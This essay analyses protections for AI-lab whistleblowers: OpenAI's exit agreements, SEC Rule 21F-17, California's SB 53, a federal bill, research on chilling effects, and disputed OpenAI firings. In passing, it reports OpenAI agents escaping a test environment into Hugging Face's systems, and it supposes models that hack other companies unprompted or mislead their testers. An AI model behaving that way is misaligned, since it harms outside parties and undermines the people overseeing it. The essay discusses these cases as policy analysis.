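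Internal reporting can also lead to retaliation. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. In 75% of successful whistleblowing cases in 2021, the person had gone to their employer first, but such people made up 95% of the documented cases of retaliation. The two figures describe different populations, so comparing them gives only a very rough estimate that people who reported internally were about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the regulator. A higher risk is plausible because a company can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

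An employee can't learn from a published policy how her company treats people who use it. AIWI therefore wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many people choose to stay anonymous and how many suffer retaliation. The anonymity figure would be particularly useful, since a high rate would suggest that staff don't trust the promise of protection. OpenAI had not committed to releasing such figures when Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* came out, shortly before Anthropic published its policy. Anthropic has promised to monitor its system and have outsiders review it, and it had previously given METR some information about how much staff used it.

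## What the law forbids, permits and requires

How much American law protects a worried AI researcher depends mainly on whom she tells. She has the most protection if she goes to a regulator, somewhat less if she goes to her own managers, very little if she talks to a newspaper, and almost none if she posts an opinion on social media.

The researcher from the earlier example would be in a much weaker position if she still worked for the company and the release she objects to broke no law. There is no single federal whistleblower law, as Sayidali and colleagues explain, and the laws that cover private-sector workers mostly deal with particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws protect only reports that an employer acted illegally, though New York's goes further.

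### Reports to the securities regulator

The federal rule that bears most directly on contracts like OpenAI's is SEC Rule 21F-17, which bars anyone from taking "any action to impede" a person from telling the SEC directly about a possible securities violation. The rule (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*) covers enforcing a confidentiality agreement and threatening to enforce one, with an exception for some information about a client's legal representation. If an employee contacts the SEC, its staff may talk to her without asking her company's lawyers. The SEC (2011) adopted the rule under the Dodd-Frank Act, which also bars employers from retaliating against people who report to the SEC.

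A company can break this rule by making a threat, even if it never punishes anyone. If the threat of losing vested equity had kept someone from contacting the SEC, OpenAI's defence that it never cancelled anyone's equity would fail.

The rule's wording is also very broad. Bishop points out in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* that "no person" could apply to anyone, and the SEC had just used the rule against a broker-dealer and two investment advisers that impeded their own clients. The text doesn't exempt private companies, and OpenAI was one in 2024. The rule might also apply to DeepMind's London contracts if Google used them to discourage a report to the SEC, although the text doesn't mention agreements made abroad.

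The SEC has actively enforced Rule 21F-17 since 2015, according to *SEC enforcement actions under exchange act rule 21F-17*, a review of settled cases that focuses on separation agreement terms. The penalties can be small. Kellogg Brown & Root paid $130,000 in the first case, according to KKC's *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, a guide from the whistleblower's law firm. That is about a quarter of the equity that one OpenAI employee was reportedly granted each year.

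### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI

On 1 July 2024, six weeks after the first reports about OpenAI's exit documents, whistleblowers wrote to SEC chair Gary Gensler asking him to investigate the company's agreements. Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024) reports that they had also given the SEC supporting documents.

CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* summarises four objections to OpenAI's agreements. The agreements allegedly made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required staff to get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, obliged them to keep violations confidential, and made them give up any reward for whistleblowing.

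If the allegations are accurate, the approval requirement is the clearest breach, because an employee would have had to warn OpenAI before reporting it. The waiver of rewards is less clearly a breach on the wording alone, because she could still report the company but would have less reason to.

The exit release that Vox published did contain an exception for complaints to government agencies. The whistleblowers may have had other documents in mind, since their complaint also covered employment and confidentiality agreements.

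Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has campaigned against restrictive NDAs for more than a decade, took up the complaint. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August and gave him two weeks to say whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced in that time.

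The second question was a good one, but the answer would have needed careful interpretation. Even one request would suggest that staff believed they needed permission. No requests might mean that staff had nothing to report or that they were afraid to ask.

The SEC declined to say whether it had received a complaint. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements, but that does not establish whether the earlier versions were illegal.

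Even a ruling against OpenAI would help our researcher little, because the rule covers only securities violations. If her employer had told investors that the model passed a test it failed, she could report that to the SEC. Releasing a model she considers dangerous is not in itself a securities violation.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, protects some warnings about danger even when the company has obeyed the law. It covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. These developers may not punish a "covered employee" for giving certain information to the state attorney general or a federal authority, or use a contract to stop the employee from doing so.

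She must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
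- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Suppose the researcher's tests show that the model sometimes breaks into other companies' systems unprompted. If she reasonably believes that one such attack could do $2 billion of damage, she can send her results to the attorney general, and her confidentiality agreement can't stop her. If she expects $300 million of damage and no casualties, this part of SB 53 doesn't protect her. It also doesn't cover harm spread over many incidents, such as a model helping to swindle a million people out of $2,000 each, even though the total would also be $2 billion.

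The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. It would probably not protect an engineer in California who shared Liguori's worry about Google's deal with the Pentagon.

Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 for this high threshold and prefer the federal standard of a "substantial and specific" danger. Their criticism is fair, but SB 53 also protects a covered employee who reports a breach of the act itself, however small the danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, so staff can safely report more when their company's framework is more specific. If the researcher's employer had skipped a test that its framework required, the release would be unlawful, and she could report it without predicting a disaster.

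A larger weakness is that a covered employee must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths caused by loss of control of a model, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. A researcher who tests for deception should qualify, but an engineer who trains the model and happens to notice the same behaviour may not.

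SB 53 leaves other employees their existing rights to report violations of the law, but our example involves no violation. An official California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes protections for "employees and contractors", but the final definition mentions only employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

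The legal protection against retaliation is real for employees who qualify. If a covered employee sues, she has to show only that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can temporarily halt the retaliation, and in deciding whether to do so must consider the "chilling effect" on colleagues, who might keep quiet out of fear. The company can't suspend that order by appealing.

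### Reports inside the company

SB 53 gives the same protection to a covered employee who reports a problem to someone with authority over her, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it. The protection doesn't extend to complaints made to other colleagues.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. They must give each person who makes a report monthly updates and share reports quarterly with officers and directors, except any accused in the report. Some of what the labs now present as good practice is therefore a legal duty. Anthropic published its reporting policy in December 2025, a month before the law took effect, and the law may have prompted it to do so.

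Staff may use the reporting channel if they believe "in good faith" that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have "reasonable cause" for that belief. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry can therefore use the channel properly and still have no protection from retaliation if her manager works out who she is.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove that such a firing was retaliation.

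Under SB 53, she would have to show only that her objections probably played a part, and OpenAI would then have to prove its own account. But her concerns would first have to fall within the act, and worries about children using a product don't obviously involve 50 casualties in one incident.

### The federal bill

A federal bill would cover far more people. Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, who report to a regulator, the attorney general, a member of Congress or a manager with the authority to act. The reports could cover violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, and failures to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health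 or national security.

Under the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* as drafted, nobody could sign away their whistleblower rights, and a company couldn't force a whistleblower into arbitration before she sought relief. She would complain to the Department of Labor and could take her case to a federal court and a jury if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay and compensation.

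Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* but want several changes. They object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". In their view, a whistleblower would have to establish both that a danger existed and that her employer had handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response as a defence.

This overstates the burden a little, because the bill protects reports of conduct that she "reasonably believes" meets the definition, even if she is wrong. The defence is still a real problem. If an employee had warned the government that the OpenAI model could get out of its test environment, before it escaped and reached Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI could have answered that the test environment was its response to that risk.

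Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They point out that it would often exclude staff at outside evaluators such as METR, because those staff don't work for the lab they are testing. Broader coverage seems right, because an evaluator may see the same alarming result as the lab's own researcher, and her employer's future access depends on the lab's goodwill.

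Another gap is that "back pay" may not include equity. If it meant salary alone, an OpenAI employee earning the pay reported in 2024 would get $600,000 for a lost year, less than the $800,000 in salary and equity she would have earned by keeping quiet. A court might make up the difference through compensatory damages, but Gitau and colleagues note that the case law on unvested equity is unsettled and ask Congress to mention equity explicitly.

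The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a page that tracks its progress. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had tried to get nearly identical protections passed faster by proposing them as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in July because they opposed the government's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*.

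*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. That month, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute sent the Senate its minimum demands for AI legislation. The letter, published by ARI (2026), cites "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason to act, but leaves whistleblower protections out of the minimum demands and lists them among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

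Broader bills may still include the protections. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft from June, has its own whistleblower provisions. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls them the best-thought-out part of the draft because they would cover the whole industry, could not be waived and would not expire. The analysis also notes that the sponsor of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, expected that bill to override state laws, including SB 53.

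That threat has receded. By 4 December three serious bills on advanced AI were before Congress, including a revised FRONTIER Act, and none would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Grassley's bill will lapse unless the current Congress passes it before a new one sits in January 2027.

### The press and social media

Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill includes journalists among the people a researcher may tell. If she gave her test results to a newspaper, neither would stop her employer from firing her or suing her for breach of confidence, even if she had already told the attorney general and nothing had happened.

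One sensible reason to treat regulators differently from newspapers is that a regulator can read a dangerous detail and keep it secret, while a newspaper can't withdraw a method it has printed. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public-records requests, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing the reports on.

The difficulty comes when the regulator does nothing. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure if reporting has failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. Their proposal resembles the fourth request in the Right to Warn letter but adds an emergency exception. Companies will worry that an employee could declare an emergency whenever she disagreed with a release, so a court would have to judge whether her belief was reasonable.

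A post that contains only opinion has even less protection. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a post on X. Lau and colleagues report that he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". Whistleblower laws usually protect people for disclosing information, but Coxon was expressing a judgement. The First Amendment did not protect him either, because it restrains the government and not private employers. Anthropic's own promise about safety concerns and nondisparagement clauses gave such a post more protection than SB 53 does.

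These protections are somewhat backwards. The researcher has a protected way to disclose confidential test results, even though they can do real damage in the wrong hands. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect her opinion of a public release, which reveals nothing confidential. OpenAI's old lifelong ban on criticism could largely have survived SB 53 if the company had made an exception for the reports that the act protects.

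### Whether vested equity can pay for silence

A former employee may still be able to argue that her promise not to criticize OpenAI never bound her. OpenAI offered her only her vested units in return, and if she had already earned those, she got nothing new for her promise. OpenAI's reply, that the units had always depended on a release, supports the waiver of legal claims more than the ban on criticism.

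The argument that the employee received nothing in return wouldn't help everyone who has signed a nondisparagement clause. Anthropic offered additional money as severance pay, and DeepMind's London staff accepted the clause as part of getting a job. Where the agreement was mutual, the employee also received the company's promise not to disparage her.

### How the law affects what companies say

Laws meant to make companies more honest can also make them more careful about who speaks. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

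The obvious way to comply is to tell the truth. A cautious legal department might also decide that fewer people should talk about risk, and only in wording it has checked. Anthropic has had another reason for caution since its November listing, because a researcher's offhand remark about a model can now affect the company's share price.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, SB 53 requires it to publicly summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. A former researcher can quote the published summaries without breaking her confidentiality agreement.

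## Why rules that are seldom enforced still silence people

OpenAI apparently never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and a Google executive has told staff in London that the company won't enforce its clause against former employees. Yet most people leaving OpenAI signed away their right to criticise it. Someone deciding whether to speak has to guess what the company will do, and if she has enough to lose, even a small risk can keep her quiet.

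### The price of a small risk

Let p be the chance, as she sees it, that the company will penalise her for speaking. L is what she would lose if it did, and B is what speaking is worth to her. She stays silent when

p × L > B

Suppose a staff member has $2 million of vested equity and thinks there is a 5% chance of losing it if she publishes an essay. Her expected loss is 0.05 × $2 million, or $100,000, so she will publish only if doing so is worth more than that to her. Even if the company doesn't intend to take her equity, the risk can still deter her unless she knows that.

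For most people $100,000 is probably too low. The formula treats a 5% chance of losing $2 million as no worse than a certain loss of $100,000, but most people would find the gamble worse if the $2 million were most of their savings. Kokotajlo's units made up about 85% of his family's net worth. B is also much smaller than the essay's value to everyone else. If her warning led the company to fix a dangerous model, millions of people might benefit, but B includes their benefit only to the extent that she cares about it.

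The probability p is the chance that the company acts against her multiplied by the chance that it would then win. If she puts these at 10% and 50%, p is 5%. Vague terms raise the second number. OpenAI's release banned "derogatory" statements, and she can't easily tell whether an arbitrator would consider an essay calling a release premature derogatory. A lawyer might tell her that the company would win only one such case in ten. Then p falls to 1%, and speaking has to be worth only $20,000. But good lawyers are expensive, OpenAI gave people seven days to find one, and the lawyer might say that the clause is unclear.

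Secrecy makes it harder to learn from other people's experience. The best evidence that a former employee could safely criticise OpenAI would have been a colleague who had signed the same agreement, criticised the company and kept his equity, but he wasn't allowed to say that he had signed. Private arbitration can also hide the outcome of any dispute. Even a record of no punishments is less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI had few occasions to punish anybody if nearly everyone obeyed the agreement.

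### Clauses that courts won't enforce

Economists have studied this kind of fear most closely in employees with noncompete clauses, which forbid them to join a competitor for some time after leaving. Courts in some American states, including California, don't enforce these clauses, so if employees there obey them anyway, the law can't be the reason.

Many workers obey contract clauses that their state does not enforce. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used a survey of about 11,500 American workers and found that people with noncompetes changed jobs less often, and were less inclined to move to competitors, whether or not their state enforced the clauses. Even in states that didn't, they frequently gave the clause as an important reason for declining a competitor's offer.

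In an earlier draft, *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (2018), 41.4% of people with a noncompete who had turned down a competitor's offer said that the clause was a factor. State law made very little difference to this, but beliefs about it made a lot. When the employer didn't know about the offer, people who were certain that it would sue and that a court would back it were 54 percentage points more likely to cite the clause. Knowing that the employer had sued a former employee added 16 points. Employers who heard about an offer reminded the employee of the clause about 40% of the time, and a reminder was associated with a 39-point increase in the likelihood of citing it.

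These are correlations from a single survey, and some people may blame a contract for a decision they would have made anyway. About two thirds of those who had ever signed a noncompete said it had never affected a decision to stay or leave. People also obey out of a sense of obligation, as well as fear. Among people with more than a bachelor's degree, 9.3% said they had felt obligated not to join a competitor, compared with 5.9% of those without a bachelor's degree. Barnes gave a similar reason for respecting her agreement with OpenAI. The formula for p, L and B doesn't account for such people unless B allows for the discomfort of breaking a promise.

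Many employees also get the law wrong. About 75% of employees in states that enforce noncompetes believe they are enforceable, but so do about 70% in states that don't, according to a review on the legal site Jotwell of work by Prescott and Starr. People's beliefs therefore hardly depend on the law where they live. *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (Prescott and Starr, 2024) concludes that wrongly believing a noncompete is enforceable probably keeps people from getting better jobs.

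The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in *Clause and Effect* (Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, 2026). The researchers worked with a finance firm that made about 14,000 offers of short contracts to freelance recruiters. They randomly removed the firm's noncompete from some contracts, left it on page seven in others, and made it prominent in the rest by mentioning it in the first message and requiring an extra signature. Every contract kept its confidentiality agreement. A competing firm later offered the recruiters work. The researchers had made sure that nobody would enforce any of the agreements.

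At first the noncompete had no detectable effect on whether recruiters went to work for the competitor, even when the clause was prominent. After the first firm sent an exit message reminding them of their obligations, moves to the competitor fell by 36% among those with the prominent clause and 52% among those with the hidden one. Removing the clause increased moves even in states where it was unenforceable.

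OpenAI's exit letter was a reminder of this kind, though far more money was at stake. In the experiment, half of the recruiters who opened a contract with the hidden clause spent 2.6 seconds or less on the page that contained it. That fits what happened at DeepMind, where some staff seem to have forgotten their clause until Liguori's resignation prompted them to check their contracts. An employer can still benefit from a clause that few people read by reminding them of it at the right moment.

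Removing the noncompete didn't make recruiters more likely to share the first firm's secrets with its competitor, and Cowgill and colleagues could rule out even small effects. The confidentiality agreement may have been enough to protect the secrets. An AI company that dropped its ban on criticism but kept its confidentiality rules might also see no increase in leaks. But a recruiter who had screened a few résumés had less to reveal, and less to be angry about, than someone who has spent three years testing models.

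In the experiment, recruiters whom the firm released early from their noncompetes were 20% more likely to apply for a job at a competitor than those still waiting for release. This gives DeepMind staff one reason to want Google to delete the old clauses rather than just promise to ignore them.

Lawyers noticed the general problem long before economists measured it. In a 1960 passage quoted by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, Harlan Blake wrote that for every covenant that reached a court, thousands had an "in terrorem effect", meaning they worked through fear.

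### What employees wrote once NDAs were narrower

A noncompete limits where someone works rather than what she says. Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr studied speech more directly, using employer reviews on Glassdoor. California and New Jersey in 2019, and Illinois in 2020, stopped employers from using confidentiality and nondisparagement terms to hide various kinds of unlawful conduct at work. An early version of the research, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), compared reviews before and after these laws, in industries where such terms were more and less common. It compared the changes with those in states that had not changed their rules.

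*How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (Upjohn Institute, 2026) reports that the average employer's rating fell by about 6%, mostly because of firms that already had low ratings. Mentions of harassment rose 24%. The section for a job's disadvantages grew about 8% longer, while the section for its advantages stayed the same length. Reviewers also became less likely to conceal details about themselves, such as their job title, by about 20% in the paper's 2022 version.

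Worsening workplaces probably don't explain these results. Narrower NDAs should discourage misconduct by making it harder for employers to hide, and people who were angrier but just as frightened would have had no reason to reveal more about who they were. Publicity is a more plausible alternative explanation. Sockin and colleagues attribute 20–30% of the effects to news coverage of NDAs, which peaked around the time the laws passed. Some people may have spoken up because the subject was in the news, without knowing that their state had changed the law.

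These reviewers could post anonymously, so the chance of a penalty was already fairly low, though not zero. More than 100 employers had sued Glassdoor to identify reviewers, but most failed. Sockin and colleagues also quote a lawyer's advice that a strong letter reminding an employee of her confidentiality obligations may get her to take a review down. Some people try to withdraw what they said without receiving a letter. Pariss Athena, who had described racism at a large technology company on a podcast, asked the host to remove the episode almost as soon as it came out because she remembered signing an NDA as an intern.

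Regulators also seem to hear more when NDAs are limited. *Building Human Capital* cites Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that such limits led to substantially more whistleblower-initiated inspections by the federal workplace safety agency.

None of these studies covers AI researchers, who are richer than most employees and find new jobs more easily. They can afford a lawyer, which should lower p, but many also have a lot of equity, which raises L. The studies are good evidence that people respond to what they think a contract will do to them, but they can't be used to estimate how many AI researchers have kept quiet for this reason.

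### Three sets of dismissals at OpenAI

Losing a job is a more ordinary risk than losing equity, and staff can see it happen to colleagues.

In April 2024, about a month before Piper's first article, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner had worked on the team Sutskever and Leike led, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two men had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said OpenAI fired him after he shared a safety document with outside researchers, so he and the company seem to agree that he shared something. An outsider would need to see the document to judge how sensitive it was and whether other staff routinely shared similar ones.

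According to a report in The Information, cited by The Decoder, Aschenbrenner was also an ally of Sutskever, who had joined the attempt to remove Altman the previous November. Colleagues could reasonably wonder whether an employee with better-placed friends would have received a warning instead, though the alliance doesn't show that OpenAI invented the leak.

Kokotajlo, who left around this time, described a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, according to Fortune (2024). He linked it to the communications and lobbying staff's growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Researchers may have worried more about annoying those departments than about being fired, as Aschenbrenner was.

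The safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026 had objected to its "adult mode", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. The accusation could be true and the real reason she was fired, or it could be a pretext. OpenAI might also have handled a real complaint more leniently if she had been less troublesome. Coworkers who didn't see the evidence have to guess which explanation is right. Sayidali and colleagues write that the difficulty of proving retaliation "is its own message to everyone still inside the company."

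In the third set of dismissals, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. It confirmed the dismissals on 1 October 2026. *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026) cites The Wall Street Journal for the allegation that they had given confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information under investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

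OpenAI may have had a serious reason for concern, because a description of how its systems fit together could help someone break into them. The company also said its safety teams see internal information that requires deep trust.

The three researchers disagreed with OpenAI about why it fired them. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which the company had brought in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that, by Korbak's account, OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR but gave no further details. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He thought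 OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the three shared or which organisation received it. If it was METR, sharing details of OpenAI's infrastructure might have created a real security risk, but METR might also have needed those details to understand how the agents got out. Korbak could then have broken a rule while doing what he thought was his job.

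OpenAI and the three researchers also disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says the researchers violated "clear policies". In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, the three say they had worked within the norms of the time and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They write that if normal conduct can suddenly get people fired, everyone at OpenAI "is left guessing where the line is."

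The claim is plausible, though Korbak and colleagues have an obvious interest in making it and offer no survey or count of frightened people. An employee who used to think a frank conversation with an evaluator was safe now has three examples to consider, and she doesn't know which details made the difference. OpenAI could reassure her by describing the violation. It may have decent reasons not to, such as protecting security details or the privacy of former employees, but if it stays silent, it has to expect staff to avoid much that its policies allow.

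### Who can criticise and stay

Many people at AI companies say alarming things in public and keep their jobs. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta published a letter about the use of AI to automate AI research. They warned of a real risk that AI's abilities would grow too fast for people to understand or control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to deliberately slow AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed it.

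However, the letter is weak evidence that companies tolerate dissent. Amodei signed it, along with several other Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, and an employee takes little risk by adding her name below her boss's. In 2024, when the Right to Warn letter asked the companies themselves to give up some control over their staff, all four current OpenAI employees who signed it did so anonymously.

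Researchers who criticise their own employer's decisions are a better test. Some do so publicly, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), which draws on Axios reporting. The most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and researchers can also get favourable vesting terms and considerable freedom to discuss their work and their competitors. A company that has just paid that much for someone will tolerate a few rude posts. If it fires them, another lab will probably hire them within days.

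In five of the six OpenAI dismissals, the company's stated ground involved confidential information. Those cases fit the simplest explanation for who gets punished, which is that companies tolerate opinions but punish disclosures. The safety executive's case doesn't fit, because the executive's reported objections were internal and OpenAI didn't allege a leak.

A company's stated reason for firing a critic is also weaker evidence of its motive than it seems. Confidentiality rules at these companies are so broad that many employees must have broken them at some point, perhaps by describing a meeting to a friend at another lab. A manager who wanted to get rid of a critic could often find such a breach. To test whether the breach was the real reason, we would need to know what happened to employees who were equally careless with secrets but had never criticised anyone. OpenAI may well treat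 them the same way, but outsiders have no figures on this.

Seniority alone isn't much protection. The executive was senior, and Gebru co-led her team at Google. Being hard to replace seems to help, and that is more common among people who build models than among people who object to them.

All six worked at OpenAI, but that doesn't show that OpenAI is unusually harsh. In early 2025 Meta fired about 20 people for leaking, and journalists follow OpenAI's personnel disputes more closely than any other company's. A less closely watched company could have dismissed people on similar terms without outsiders hearing of it, particularly if its severance agreements required secrecy.

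Signing in large numbers does seem to reduce the risk to each person. Suppose OpenAI had wanted to punish its 394 signatories but could spare only three of them. Each would have faced a risk of less than 1%, so with $2 million at stake, signing would have had to be worth about $15,000 to that person, instead of the $100,000 in the earlier example. Staff can share the risk this way when they make a general statement that hundreds of them believe, but not when they disclose a worrying test result that only a few people have seen, because the company would know whom to ask about it.

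## How restricted speech can change the speaker's own beliefs

Fear of losing her job or equity can keep a researcher quiet without changing her mind. But she may keep quiet for years, and that silence may eventually change her opinion. Kelman (1953), in *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction*, wrote that very little was known about how conformity relates to real changes in attitude, and that some people conform outwardly to their group's norms without accepting them.

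Later experiments, mostly on students, cover three separate situations: people say something because it suits the listener, leave out part of a subject they are discussing, or encounter a ban on a particular message. People tend to remember things as they described them and to forget what they left out, but a ban can make them more sympathetic to the banned message.

Suppose the researcher who thinks her employer released a model too early gives ten talks about its safety testing over two years. The communications team has approved her slides, and the agreed line is that the company tested this model more thoroughly than any before it. She describes several of the tests in detail. The model sometimes misled its testers, and nobody had time to find out why. This worries her, but she leaves it out because the communications team has told her not to raise it. Every talk therefore puts her in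 all three situations at once.

### Saying what suits the listener

In 1978 Higgins and Rholes asked people to read a short essay about a man whose behaviour a reader could admire or dislike. The participants then described him so that a listener, who they had heard either liked or disliked him, could identify him. They wrote warmer descriptions for a listener who liked him and colder ones for a listener who didn't. Shaping a message to fit what listeners seem to want is called audience tuning.

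When the participants later tried to recall the essay itself, their memories were slanted the same way as their descriptions, even after two weeks. *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) reports that this bias disappeared in people who expected to write a description but never did. Knowing the listener's opinion therefore did not bias people's memories unless they also put the slanted version into words. Psychologists call this the "saying-is-believing" effect.

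Echterhoff and colleagues investigated why this happens. They gave 65 students at the University of Cologne six ambiguous passages about a student called Michael, who might seem adventurous to one reader and reckless to another. Each participant wrote a description of Michael for another volunteer, Armin, who supposedly had to pick him out of a group. The experimenter casually told some participants that Armin liked Michael and others that he didn't. Ten minutes after the participants wrote their descriptions, the experimenter told them whether Armin had identified Michael, then asked them to recall the original passages, word for word if possible.

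Two coders rated each recollection from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive). Among participants who heard that Armin had succeeded, the average was 0.84 if Armin liked Michael and −0.63 if he didn't. Among those who heard that he had failed, the averages were 0.16 and 0.00, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups had slanted their descriptions before they heard this, so the slanting alone can't explain the biased memories. The participants apparently also needed to feel that Armin saw Michael the way they had described him. Psychologists call this feeling a shared reality.

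The gap after a success was about 1.2 standard deviations, which is large for psychology but amounts to only about 1.5 points on an 11-point scale. The participants remembered Michael as somewhat nicer or nastier.

In a second experiment, with 66 students, Armin was either a fellow university student or a trainee hairdresser. Participants slanted their descriptions for both, but their memories showed a clear matching slant only when they had written for the fellow student. They also trusted the fellow student's judgement of other people more, and participants with more trust had more biased memories.

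People's own words may still influence their beliefs when they address someone they don't trust. Participants who wrote for the hairdresser remembered Michael about half a point more favourably if Armin liked him, compared with 1.7 points for those who wrote for the fellow student. The study used a sample just big enough to detect large effects, so it could easily have missed a small one.

### Speaking for money, or on instructions

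A researcher at an AI company has reasons to repeat an agreed line that are unrelated to sharing her listeners' view. She is paid, and refusing might annoy her manager. Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009) describe experiments on this sort of motive. Some participants could earn money by writing a description that suited the audience, and others had to amuse the audience with a caricature. Both groups slanted their descriptions even more than people in the usual version of the experiment, but their memories showed no bias.

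The listener's status had a similar effect. Students in another experiment described an employee either to a fellow temp or to a member of the company's board. Both groups adjusted their descriptions to suit the listener, but only those who had addressed the temp later remembered the employee as they had described them. The board member knew more about judging employees, so expertise alone doesn't make people adopt a listener's view. They seem to need to trust the listener and want some closeness with them.

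Self-doubt makes people more susceptible to influence from their own words. Researchers gave some participants invented feedback that they were bad at judging others. These participants adjusted their messages to suit their audience more than participants who had received praise did, and theirs were the only memories that shifted to match what they had said.

In the experiments so far, people slanted their messages of their own accord. In an experiment that Todorov published in 2002, which Echterhoff and colleagues summarise, some participants were explicitly told to make the description fit the audience. Their overall impression of the man showed no bias, presumably because they knew why they had written what they did, but their memories of what he had done were still biased. This is the closest of these experiments to message discipline, and the result is a bit worrying because a speaker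 may correct her opinion for a slant that somebody asked for but not her memory of the facts.

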